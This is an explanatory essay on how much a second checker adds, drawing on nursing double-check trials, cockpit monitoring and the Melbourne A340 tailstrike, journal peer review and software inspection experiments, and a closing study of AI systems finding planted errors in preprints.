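The trial compared independent double checks with single checks. It had no group doing primed checks, so it can't show how much a hospital would gain by stopping its nurses from talking, or whether an editor should hide Anna's marks from Ben.

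### Less effort or the same blind spots

A pair can catch fewer errors than the product rule predicts because both people miss the same errors, or because each checks less carefully than they would alone. If every nurse in the trial had been as careful in a pair as when working alone, a correlation of about 0.5 between the two nurses' misses would explain the overall shortfall. For experienced nurses, the correlation would be about 0.17.

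Correlation can't explain the early-career result in the same way. Even if two nurses missed exactly the same errors, they would still catch 73%, as many as one nurse alone, but the pairs caught 67%. Some of that difference is probably chance. But for a second nurse to add nothing, both would have to miss the same errors, which isn't very likely. It seems more likely that they checked less well when paired.

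The trial compared how many errors nurses detected as the only checker with how many they detected as the first of two. Early-career nurses did 26% better as the only checker, which suggests that their detection rate fell from 73% to about 58% when they knew somebody would check after them. The researchers call this social loafing.

Loafing doesn't fully explain why the pairs caught only 67% of errors. If each nurse caught 58% and their misses were independent, a pair would catch 82%. This calculation assumes that the second nurse did as well as the first, which may be wrong. If it's roughly right, either the nurses missed many of the same errors, or one sometimes persuaded the other to drop an objection and the error wasn't counted as caught. A new nurse who is unsure of herself may not press an objection, particularly with a senior colleague.

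In the trial, pairs of nurses caught more planted errors than single nurses did. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect these errors when working in pairs than when checking alone, but this figure appears to describe the first checker's own performance, before the second nurse contributes.

On that reading, a 10% drop takes the first nurse's detection rate from 66.3% to about 60%, so she misses about 40 errors in every 100. The pair misses about 22, so the second nurse catches about 18 of those 40, or about 45%. Those 18 outnumber the six or seven errors lost through the first nurse's lower performance, but 45% is less than half of the 95% that ISMP quotes for a good independent check.

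Detection rates also can't show that the nurses tried less hard. The first of two checkers might have tried just as hard but been more rushed or distracted because a colleague was waiting. To show loafing, a researcher needs to measure effort as well as results.

### Measuring effort in the laboratory

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which volunteers searched blurred images, made to look like mammograms, for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. They could sharpen only a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it, which let the computer record how much of each image they examined and for how long. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and about 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. The paired inspectors' computers weren't connected, and Cymek combined their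 results afterwards.

In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see the first inspector's marks. Both inspectors spent as long on the images and covered as much of them as people working alone, although Cymek had expected both to loaf. Solo inspectors found 39.8% of the targets and pairs found 70.9%. Cymek gives the product-rule prediction for two solo inspectors as 64.9%, but her averages give 63.7%.

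First inspectors found 49.7% of the targets and second inspectors found 45.6%. Both rates were somewhat above the solo rate, though the differences could be due to chance. If the two inspectors' misses had been independent, the pairs would have found 72.6% of the targets, slightly more than they did. Their misses therefore overlapped slightly more than chance would produce, with a correlation of about 0.07, so a tendency to miss different targets doesn't explain why the pairs beat the prediction.

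In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks showed every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either.

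After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 34% of the targets, and solo inspectors found 36% of the same targets. The second inspectors were therefore not noticeably worse at finding what their partner had missed, even after 240 images in which that partner had missed nothing. They also raised fewer false alarms, 0.4 per person compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors.

Cymek's experiments come closer than the nursing trial to testing whether a second checker should see the first result. In the last quarter of the images, pairs found 70% of the targets when the second inspector couldn't see any marks and 67% when she could. But those figures come from separate experiments with different volunteers, and neither was large enough to detect a modest amount of loafing, so a 10% drop like the one Westbrook reports could easily have gone unnoticed.

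Other laboratory work did find loafing. Cymek describes a study in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. When the first reviewer had done a very good job, the second spent less time on the document and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first had done a poor job. An editor who wants a careful second check might therefore do better not to tell the second reviewer how good the first one is.

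Nurses may also have more reason to loaf than Cymek's volunteers, who were paired with strangers and had no patients to look after. ISMP says many practitioners see the main purpose of a double check as sharing responsibility for the drug. A safety officer in Halligan's survey worried that each nurse relies more on the other's check than on her own, giving both a false sense of security.

### Which checks are worth keeping

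In the 2026 trial, independent double checks took 4.96 minutes longer per set of drugs than single checks. In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or about 107 hours per 1,000 checks, not counting the time it took to find a second nurse.

The trial's researchers conclude that independent double checks may be unsuitable as a universal strategy, and that hospitals might improve safety more by helping nurses check well on their own. The first conclusion follows fairly well from the cost and the uneven benefit. The second is a reasonable proposal, but the trial didn't test it, because its single checks were ordinary ones. Westbrook also now has a position to defend, since she helped form a coalition of hospitals, policymakers, clinicians and patients that wants to end mandatory double-checking.

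In its 2019 reply, which predates the trial, ISMP explicitly stopped short of recommending double checks for all high-risk drugs or all children. Most of the studies in Koyama's review covered every drug a hospital gave or whole classes, such as all intravenous drugs, and only two tested checks on selected high-risk drugs. ISMP also wants hospitals to first try barriers that don't depend on anyone's vigilance, such as barcode scanning and computer alerts that staff can't override.

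The newer evidence partly supports keeping a few well-placed checks. The trial found that independent checks catch more errors overall, and five minutes is little time to spend when the drug could kill a child. The Sydney results for optional checks suggest that a check works better when someone has a reason to ask for it.

The weakness in ISMP's position is that it relies on checks being independent. Nurses in the Sydney study had a detailed policy but checked independently only 1% of the time. Nurses in the 2026 trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. A hospital that required them for only five drugs might do better, since its nurses would have more time for each check, but neither study tested this.

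Konwinski's project in Michigan is closer to a test of ISMP's recommendation, because the children's intensive care unit dropped double checks specifically for high-risk drugs. Westbrook reports that errors, deaths and length of stay didn't rise over 40 months and 4,417 children. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the share of nurses who favoured single checks rose from 59% to 94%. But the error count relied on staff reports, and a few extra mistakes a year would be hard to detect in a unit's death rate.

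English researchers are preparing a more careful test. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, plan to replace most routine double checks with single ones in six clinical services at three hospital trusts. New and temporary staff will be encouraged to use a "supported single check", in which a nurse prepares and checks the drug herself but asks a colleague about one thing, such as a difficult calculation. The supported check doesn't include a full second check, unlike the optional checks in Sydney. Observers will record errors before and after the change, but the study has no control group and is meant only to find out whether a full randomised trial would be practical.

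## Why pilots miss each other's errors

Airline pilots check each other while working on a shared task, as nurses do when double-checking a drug. The flying pilot controls the aircraft, often through the autopilot, while the monitoring pilot watches the instruments and the flying pilot. The captain and the more junior first officer commonly swap these roles between flights.

Pilots also use checklists. Before most checklists, a pilot sets the switches from memory in a fixed order, called a flow. The monitoring pilot then reads out an item, such as "landing gear". The flying pilot looks at it and gives a standard answer, such as "down, three green" (three green lights show that the wheels have locked). The monitoring pilot looks too, but after hearing the answer, so this second look is a sequential check.

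An editor could arrange something similar by seating Anna and Ben at one desk. Ben would read each statement in the manual aloud, Anna would say "correct", and Ben would glance at the statement himself while answering the telephone.

### What an observer saw on 60 flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports how well these safeguards worked on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit and noted every departure from the airline's procedures, however small. He counted 899 deviations, about 15 per flight, and recorded whether anyone corrected them.

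| Type of deviation | Example | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures | Setting a system wrongly | 314 | 35% |
| Checklists | Answering without looking | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | Omitting a callout or verification | 391 | 6% |
| All | | 899 | 18% |

The other pilot made only 63% of the catches, which covered about 11% of all deviations. The pilot who had made the deviation, or outsiders such as air traffic controllers, made the remaining catches.

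The crews' 18% catch rate is not directly comparable with the 66% of planted errors that single nurses caught in the 2026 trial, because nearly two-thirds of the crews' deviations were lapses in the checks themselves. To catch one of those, a pilot has to notice that a colleague hasn't checked something. Crews caught one of 113 omitted verifications, but in most of those cases there was probably nothing wrong with the item. On one flight, for example, conversation distracted the captain from verifying a new altitude that the first officer had set correctly.

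The 35% for primary procedures is a better guide to how often crews catch mistakes in operating the aircraft, but it averages very different rates. Crews caught 14 of 18 deviations in using the autopilot control panel, but only 32 of 62 wrongly configured systems. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots are more likely to challenge deviations that are easy to see or likely to cause trouble.

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of the deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% had no visible effect. But a skipped check leaves the crew unprotected when something is wrong. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a first officer who swapped the digits of a heading while the captain was steering onto the runway. The captain didn't verify it, and Berman had to speak up to reduce the risk of a conflict with other traffic.

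Other researchers have reported higher catch rates. In a 1999 study by Klinect and colleagues, which also put observers in cockpits, crews caught 36% of errors. Dismukes and Berman think their own figure is lower partly because they deliberately recorded trivial deviations, and the counts support this. Klinect's observers recorded 1.84 errors per flight, of which crews corrected about 0.7. Berman recorded 15 deviations per flight, about eight times as many, and his crews corrected about 2.7, or four times as many.

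The highest figure, 63%, comes from a 2006 flight simulator study by Thomas and Petrilli. Dismukes and Berman point out that simulators don't fully reproduce the pressures and opportunities for error of a real flight.

Berman's counts are uncertain because there was room for only one observer, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same things. He also had to use the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking.

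Low catch rates alone don't show that parallel checking would catch more errors. Dismukes and Berman had no comparison group of pilots who checked separately, and such pilots might have missed the same switches. Much of the work also can't be done in parallel, since two pilots can't independently land the same aircraft.

### Seeing what one expects to see

Dismukes and Berman offer what they call "somewhat speculative" explanations for the missed checks. The main one is that pilots see what they expect, because a switch is almost always in the correct position. In one example of what they call "looking without seeing", a captain looked straight at an air supply switch and answered "On" when it was off.

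A pilot who set a switch a minute ago may answer a checklist item from memory instead of looking again, and may confuse this flight with an earlier one. The spoken answer can also become automatic after hundreds of repetitions. Pilots seldom learn that they have skipped a check, because doing so usually has no consequences.

These explanations apply to every check of the same item, so repeating a check may achieve less than the product rule suggests. At one airline, only a few of the Boeing 737s needed the first officer to switch the pressurisation system to flight mode. On one of these aircraft, the first officer forgot, and both pilots then missed the omission on two later checklists that covered the same panel. A crew used to the more common aircraft would have had the same wrong expectation at each check.

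A similar sequence killed all 121 people on a Helios Airways 737 in 2005. Maintenance staff had apparently left the pressurisation on manual, and the pilots did not notice this during their preflight procedures or two checklists. They then mistook the warning horn for a different alarm and lost consciousness.

Monitoring also competes with other work. *Designing a Better Error Trap* describes a crew that omitted a required altitude callout while hurrying to descend, and notes that pilots tend to drop monitoring when they need it most. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, add that airlines don't reward monitoring. If a first officer watches the taxi route instead of entering take-off data, the captain may notice only the delay.

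A pilot who notices an error may not mention it. Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12.1% of captains' deviations. The two ranks made similar numbers of deviations, so captains didn't simply have more to catch. If first officers notice as many deviations as captains do, they must stay silent about more than half of those a captain would mention.

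Berman couldn't tell whether pilots had noticed an error and stayed silent or hadn't noticed it, but simulator studies suggest that both matter. In those studies, captains tended to give commands while first officers tended to hint, and first officers were less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. Pilots of either rank most often said they had stayed silent because the error seemed too minor. The next most common reason was that they hadn't noticed it.

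Parallel review could help when a pilot would otherwise stay silent, because Ben would write down his objections before learning whether they contradicted Anna. Familiarity may also help. Crews flying together for the first time made 22.4 deviations per flight, compared with 14.2 for other crews, though only eight flights had first-time crews and the difference was only borderline significant. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots coordinate better, and may challenge each other more readily, once they have worked together.

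Sumwalt and colleagues cite a US government study that found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of 37 airline accidents attributed to crews. This shows that monitoring failures can be serious, but not how common they are, because the study didn't include flights on which the monitoring pilot caught the error and prevented an accident.

### Two people and one automated aid

Modern crews also have automated systems that warn them of problems, and may rely on the systems' output instead of looking for evidence themselves. This is called automation bias. It can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system gives no alert, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicts.

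*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes experiments on both that her group ran with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre. In the first, 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid sometimes wasn't.

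On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Although the aid made students somewhat less vigilant, it helped them when it was right and improved their performance overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 without it.

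The second experiment tested whether another person would restore that vigilance. All 144 students had the aid, with 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Participants again had six chances to make each kind of error. On average, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone on either. In the journal version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick conclude that crews and solo performers were equally likely to make each kind.

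The experiment found no significant difference between pairs and students working alone, and it was large enough to rule out a big difference but not a small one. An average of 1.85 omissions out of six is a miss rate of about 31%. If students working alone missed 31% of events and the members of a pair missed events independently, a pair would miss about 10%, or 0.6 events. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap that large, but it could easily have failed to detect a reduction of half an event.

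The experiment doesn't show why the second person added so little. Both students watched the same screen and relied on the same aid, so their misses had a shared cause. Social loafing and the co-pilot's arithmetic may have contributed. Only the pilot could press a button, so the co-pilot also had to get the pilot to act. A parallel version would have given each student a screen and a set of buttons, and combined their responses.

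Skitka's team also varied the training. They told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught the rest about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with the errors explained | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors was the only training that significantly reduced commission errors, and nothing reduced omission errors. Adding "Verify" to each on-screen instruction didn't help with either. Training probably helped only with commission errors because people can check a wrong instruction, but have no reason to look when an alert is missing. For the same reason, warning Ben about Anna's mistakes might make him more sceptical of her marks without making him read her unmarked pages better.

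The participants were students playing a simple game, which limits what we can conclude about airline crews. In a companion study at NASA, professional pilots working in pairs made such errors too, but the study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

### One wrong digit in Melbourne

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board ran off the end of the runway as it took off from Melbourne. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) traces the accident to one wrong digit.

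Before each take-off, the crew typed the aircraft's weight into a laptop, which calculated how much thrust to use and how fast the aircraft had to be going before the pilot raised its nose. The aircraft's flight computer had the correct weight, 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9, but typed 262.9. For that weight, the laptop gave a speed of 145 knots instead of 161, and a thrust setting that was too low. He copied the weight and the results onto the flight plan.

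The first officer thought one of the results "looked high" and intended to check it, but other tasks distracted him. He also believed later checks would reveal any mistake. The ATSB describes five such checks.

| Check | What the pilots should have compared | Why the error survived |
|---|---|---|
| Captain reviews the laptop entries | The typed weight and the flight computer's weight | Other activity in the cockpit probably distracted him |
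| Pilots compare weights aloud | The same two weights | They omitted the check while the first officer was busy with air traffic control |
| Pilots confirm the results the captain has entered | The laptop's results and the first officer's copy of them | Both sets came from the same wrong calculation |
| First officer reads out the take-off weights | The flight computer's weight and the one on the flight plan | He misread the wrong weight as 326.9, then "corrected" it to 362.9 |
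| Pilots compare "green dot" speeds | 265 knots from the flight computer and 225 from the laptop | The captain accepted 265, perhaps because both numbers end in 5 |

Only the third check had a design that carried the error forward. It could reveal a typing mistake made while copying the results, but not a mistake in the weight used to calculate them. In the other four checks, the pilots had a correct figure available and still didn't find the wrong one. During the fourth, the first officer even removed some of the evidence by changing the weight on the flight plan, because he assumed he had copied it incorrectly.

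The last check is the most interesting for anyone choosing between parallel and sequential review. Green dot speed is a reference speed that depends mainly on weight, and the flight computer had calculated it from the correct weight. The crew therefore already had two separately calculated values, which should have agreed within 2 knots but differed by 40.

Experience didn't help the pilots spot the error either. They flew several types of Airbus with very different loads, and in the previous two months their take-off speeds had varied by more than 50 knots. All four pilots, including the relief crew, had seen figures much like the wrong ones on the same model of aircraft. The captain and first officer told investigators that such figures became "just numbers".

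The crew were not in a hurry either, since the aircraft left the gate seven minutes early. When the first officer tried to raise the nose, the aircraft was too slow to lift off and its tail struck the runway. The captain selected full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, hitting a light and several antennae. It landed safely after dumping fuel. *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport* (Ballard, 2021) reports that the crew noticed the wrong weight only while preparing for that landing.

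### What two separate calculations would catch

The captain could have done his own calculation before seeing the first officer's. The aircraft carried a spare laptop, and he could have taken the weight directly from the loadsheet, the document that lists the aircraft's weight and balance. Unless he had made the same slip, which is unlikely, the two laptops would have shown different speeds, thrust settings and wing flap positions.

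Running the calculation a second time would have taken about as long as checking the laptop entries. The cockpit recording shows that the first officer took 26 seconds to run it and copy down the results. The captain then spent 29 seconds checking the entries, during which somebody made an unrelated remark and both pilots replied.

But someone would still have had to notice that the results differed, and this crew had accepted a 40-knot difference. A program would compare the two sets of results more reliably, as it would have for the pharmacist who misread 0.68 as 0.068.

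An earlier accident shows even more clearly that a separate calculation doesn't catch an error unless someone compares the answers. In Auckland in 2003, the first officer of a Boeing 747 wrote down a take-off weight of 247.4 tonnes instead of 347.4. The flight computer had calculated its own speeds from the right weight. The captain replaced them with the first officer's speeds, although the two sets differed by about 20 knots, and the tail struck the runway.

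Two separate calculations can also contain the same mistake. In Copenhagen in 1999, the first officer of a Boeing 767 entered the aircraft's weight without fuel where the system needed its take-off weight. He had previously flown an aircraft that required the weight without fuel. A colleague with the same background could easily have made the same mistake working alone.

In Shanghai in 2005, an A340 crew used the aircraft's weight without fuel as its take-off weight. All of them had flown the 767, which has a take-off weight similar to that figure, so the error probably looked normal to everyone. Pilots who had trained on different aircraft from one another might have been more likely to notice it.

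Two calculations would also not reveal an error in a loadsheet that both pilots copied from. The ATSB found that dispatchers, who work outside the cockpit, had sometimes made the original mistake. To catch such mistakes, someone would have to check the loadsheet against the actual fuel, passengers and cargo. A late change in the load would also make both calculations out of date.

These cases show which errors two calculations could catch, but not how often they would catch them, because investigators hear mainly about the take-offs on which the checks failed. The ATSB says that reported cases of serious take-off data errors occurred at least once a year over the two decades to 2009, and that the real number may have been higher.

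### Improving the shared check

Aviation has responded to weak monitoring mainly by trying to improve the shared check rather than replacing it with separate ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expanded its guidance on monitoring in 2003, and many airlines now say "monitoring pilot" instead of "pilot not flying". Dismukes and Berman want pilots to slow down and point at each item as they check it. They also praise captains who say at the start of a flight that they expect to make errors and want the first officer to point them out.

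US Airways instructors programmed subtle faults into simulator sessions, such as an autopilot that failed to level off at the right altitude. Sumwalt and colleagues, two of whom were pilots at the airline, write that trainees usually missed the first fault but had learned to watch for them by the third session. They give no figures and had no comparison group, and trainees who have learned to expect faults in a simulator may still relax on a real flight.

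After Melbourne, the ATSB issued a safety recommendation to the FAA and an advisory notice to two international aviation organisations. The investigators also pointed out that nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots how quickly the aircraft was accelerating or how quickly it needed to, so they had to judge by feel. A display of both would be a safeguard that doesn't depend on a second person's check.

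Aircraft maintenance separates the worker from the checker more strictly. Section 121.371 of the US federal aviation regulations bars anyone who did a job on an airliner from doing the required inspection of that work. European rules require some way of catching errors after a critical maintenance task, and an independent inspection by a second qualified person is one accepted option.

"Independent" here means that the inspector didn't do the work. The check is still sequential, because the inspector sees the finished job and knows that a colleague considered it sound. Full separation would make little sense, since two mechanics can't each tighten the same bolt and compare results. The inspector can, however, look up the correct tightness in the manual instead of asking the mechanic. This guards against the mechanic misreading the manual, but not against a misprint in it.

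## How much parallel readers catch: peer review and software inspection

Reviewers at scientific journals work more independently than checkers in hospitals or airlines do. An editor usually sends a manuscript to two or three reviewers, who read it separately and write their reports without seeing each other's. The editor then decides which objections the authors have to answer. This is independent parallel review, and experiments with planted errors suggest that each reviewer misses most of the errors.

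### What one journal reviewer finds

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on two of the weaknesses on average, a miss rate of 75%.

The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. This kind of blinding hides the authors' names, not another reviewer's findings. Neither made a significant difference. Reviewers who signed found 1.7 weaknesses when they didn't know who the authors were and 1.8 when they did. For those who didn't sign, the figures were 2.1 and 1.9, respectively. This is mildly discouraging for an editor who hopes to prevent social loafing by asking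 Anna and Ben to sign for every chapter of the manual. But signing a whole report doesn't commit a reviewer to having read the appendices, so signing chapter by chapter might still work.

A larger experiment at the *BMJ* found similar miss rates. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors planted. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed between 67% and 71% of the major errors.

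Schroter's team also randomised the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. According to ASAPbio's summary of the trial, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group after training, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane reviewed ten studies of training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials and found no effect on the quality of reports, but this is a different outcome from error detection, and the estimate was imprecise.

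These miss rates count the errors that reviewers didn't report, which may include some they noticed. A reviewer from an eight-error *BMJ* experiment, probably the one above, explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that the review had listed three fatal flaws and offered a closer look if the editors wanted one. This is sensible for a hopeless paper, since a journal needs only one good reason to reject it. However, Schroter's reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others. Over 60% of them reported the most commonly detected error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection.

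The editor of a manual has to correct every error, so a reviewer who stops after the three worst is much less useful. Telling reviewers that the editor wants a complete list would help.

Small discrepancies may be even harder to find than flaws in method. An editorial summarised by the NHS cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. If that is the average for one reader, three independent readers would together find about 14%.

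### What two or three reviewers would find together

The table applies the product rule to the averages from both experiments. It assumes that the planted errors are equally hard to find, that reviewers' misses are independent, and that the editor acts on any objection.

| Paper | Errors planted | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee | 8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
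| Schroter, first paper | 9 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Schroter, second paper | 9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Schroter, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Adding a second reviewer seems well worthwhile. On Schroter's first paper, the first reviewer would catch 2.6 errors and the second would add 1.8. But two reviewers would still miss about half the errors, and the journal would need seven to catch 90%.

The averages don't show how much the reviewers' lists overlapped. Two reviewers who each find 2.58 errors could find anywhere from 2.58 to 5.16 between them. The product rule's estimate of 4.4 is probably too high, because some errors were easier to spot than others. Suppose three of the nine errors each had a 60% chance of being found and the other six each had a 13% chance. One reviewer would still find 2.58 on average, but two would find 4.0 and three would find 4.9, about one fewer than the table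 predicts for three.

Reviewers also differed in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same independent chance of finding each error. An equal mix of weak reviewers who find 1.2 errors on average and strong ones who find 4.0 would produce the observed spread.

Such a mixture doesn't change how many errors an average pair finds, but it matters a lot to an individual author. A quarter of papers would go to two weak reviewers, who would find about 2.2 of the nine errors between them, and another quarter to two strong ones, who would find 6.2. An editor who knows which reviewers are weak can avoid pairing them.

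Another option is to add a different kind of reviewer. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, which normally used two clinical reviewers. The journal randomly assigned papers to an additional statistical reviewer, a checklist, both or neither. Adding a statistician improved the quality of reporting, which the trial measured instead of counting planted errors. The result fits Littlewood and Miller's argument for mixing methods, but no group had a third clinician instead of a statistician, so part of the benefit may have come from having a third reader.

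### Disagreement about merit

Journal reviewers are better known for disagreeing than for missing errors. Discover describes a meta-analysis by Bornmann and colleagues in which reviewers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

In the most famous demonstrations, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees independently review about 10% of submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021.

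The committees disagreed a lot, but less than they would have by chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of each other's acceptances. If each committee accepts exactly 25% of submissions and rejects half of the other's acceptances, the correlation between their verdicts is about a third.

We can't convert that correlation into a correlation between missed errors. Two committees count as agreeing if they both overlook the same faulty proof and accept the paper, but they count as disagreeing if both find the fault and only one considers it serious enough for rejection.

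Godlee's trial shows more directly that reviewers can detect similar numbers of weaknesses but make different recommendations. Compared with the other reviewers, those who didn't know the authors' identities had about half the odds of recommending rejection but found about as many weaknesses.

Disagreement is also easier to use when it is about errors. If only Anna marks a voltage as wrong, the editor can look it up, and her mark helps even though Ben didn't make it. If Anna finds a chapter interesting and Ben finds it dull, the editor can't look up who is right. Low agreement between reviewers is therefore a problem for a conference that has to rank papers, but it may be a good sign for an editor collecting errors, if the objections are correct.

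### Reviewers who see other opinions

Many journals and conferences let reviewers see one another's opinions after they have written their own. This could lose some of the advantage of parallel review if reviewers then change their opinions to match.

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, tested whether reviewers change their scores after seeing other reviewers' scores. At seven US medical schools, 277 faculty members each scored some of 47 research proposals, then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could change their own. They did so nearly half the time. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited researchers changed theirs 24% less often than others, although the reviewers were anonymous to one another.

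Those differences are a reason to keep the original scores. If reviewers revise their scores and the editor sees only the revised ones, those least willing to change their minds will have the most influence, whether or not they are right.

Reviewers seldom raised very low scores, though, possibly because a low score is often based on a specific flaw, which another reviewer's enthusiasm doesn't remove. If so, discussion may change reviewers' general impressions more than their objections to errors. This is a guess, because the experiment recorded scores, not errors.

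In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2023), Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether the first person to speak in a discussion pulls everyone else towards their view. At a large machine learning conference, the organisers randomly chose whether to ask a more positive or a more negative reviewer to open the discussion of a paper. Across 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers, the researchers found no evidence that the opener's opinion affected whether the conference accepted the paper.

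The two results are compatible. Stelmakh's reviewers had all formed opinions before the discussion, and one another's reviews could influence them no matter who spoke first. The trial shows only that the order of speaking didn't matter much, so an editor who asks Anna and Ben to compare finished lists probably doesn't need to worry about who starts.

Neither experiment shows whether discussion makes people withdraw correct objections, as happened in some of the nursing pairs that Douglass and colleagues studied. The editor can guard against this by keeping both readers' original lists and checking any mark dropped after the discussion.

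### Several teams inspecting one document

In a software inspection, people read a program or design document for defects, usually first alone and then in a meeting where they pool their findings. Software engineers have varied the number of teams and the order in which the teams work, which journals rarely do.

In *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992) gave nine teams the same description of what a program should do, with a known number of faults planted in it. The teams worked separately, and the researchers combined their lists of faults, a method they called N-fold inspection. An average team found about 35% of the faults, while all nine together found about 78%.

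That is more than twice what one team found. If the teams' misses had been independent and every fault equally hard to find, nine teams would have caught about 98% of the faults, four would have caught 82%, and three 73%. The nine real teams therefore caught about as many faults as three or four independent ones would have.

The shortfall fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory of unequal difficulty. It also suggests that an editor with a budget for nine teams should consider hiring fewer and spending the rest on a different kind of check, such as a program that looks for contradictions in the document. No team in the experiment could see an earlier team's list, so the results can't show whether teams that could would have found more or less.

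Porter, Siy, Toman and Votta (1997) came closer to comparing parallel with sequential inspection in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large-Scale Software Development*. They worked with professional developers on a commercial product, and randomly varied three things for each piece of code:

- whether a team had one, two or four reviewers
- whether one team or two inspected the code
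- when there were two teams, whether the author repaired the defects found by the first team before the second team started.

Without the repair, both teams inspected the same code, as in parallel review. With the repair, the second team inspected a corrected version. This should have favored sequential checking, because the second team couldn't waste time finding the same defects again, even without seeing the first team's list, and it could catch mistakes the author had made while repairing them.

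None of the three changes significantly affected how many defects the inspections found. Some combinations made inspections take much longer, particularly when the second team had to wait for repairs. On this evidence, a company choosing between the two arrangements would run the teams in parallel to get its code back sooner.

The lack of an effect is less surprising in the comparison of two teams of two with one team of four. Both use four readers, and if all four read the code alone before any meeting, splitting them up changes little. It is harder to explain why larger teams didn't clearly find more defects than smaller ones. Perhaps their members found many of the same defects, or read less carefully when more people were reading the same code.

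The experiment may also have missed a real difference. The code was genuine, so nobody knew how many defects it contained, and a team that found few might have been careless or might have had good code. In a later analysis, Porter and colleagues concluded that differences between the pieces of code and between the people explained more of the variation than the structure of the inspection did. For the editor, choosing Anna and Ben well may therefore matter more than deciding how to arrange their work.

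### AI systems as extra reviewers

AI systems now review scientific papers, and having several read the same paper separately costs little money. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems such as contradictions between sections. They ranged from a typo to percentages that added up to more than 100%.

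When given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Skepthical, the Zubeldia team's own system, did best on those papers, finding 70.6%. It combines several companies' models, runs calculations and retrieves the cited papers. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best, at 81.1%, though its lead over Skepthical could be due to chance.

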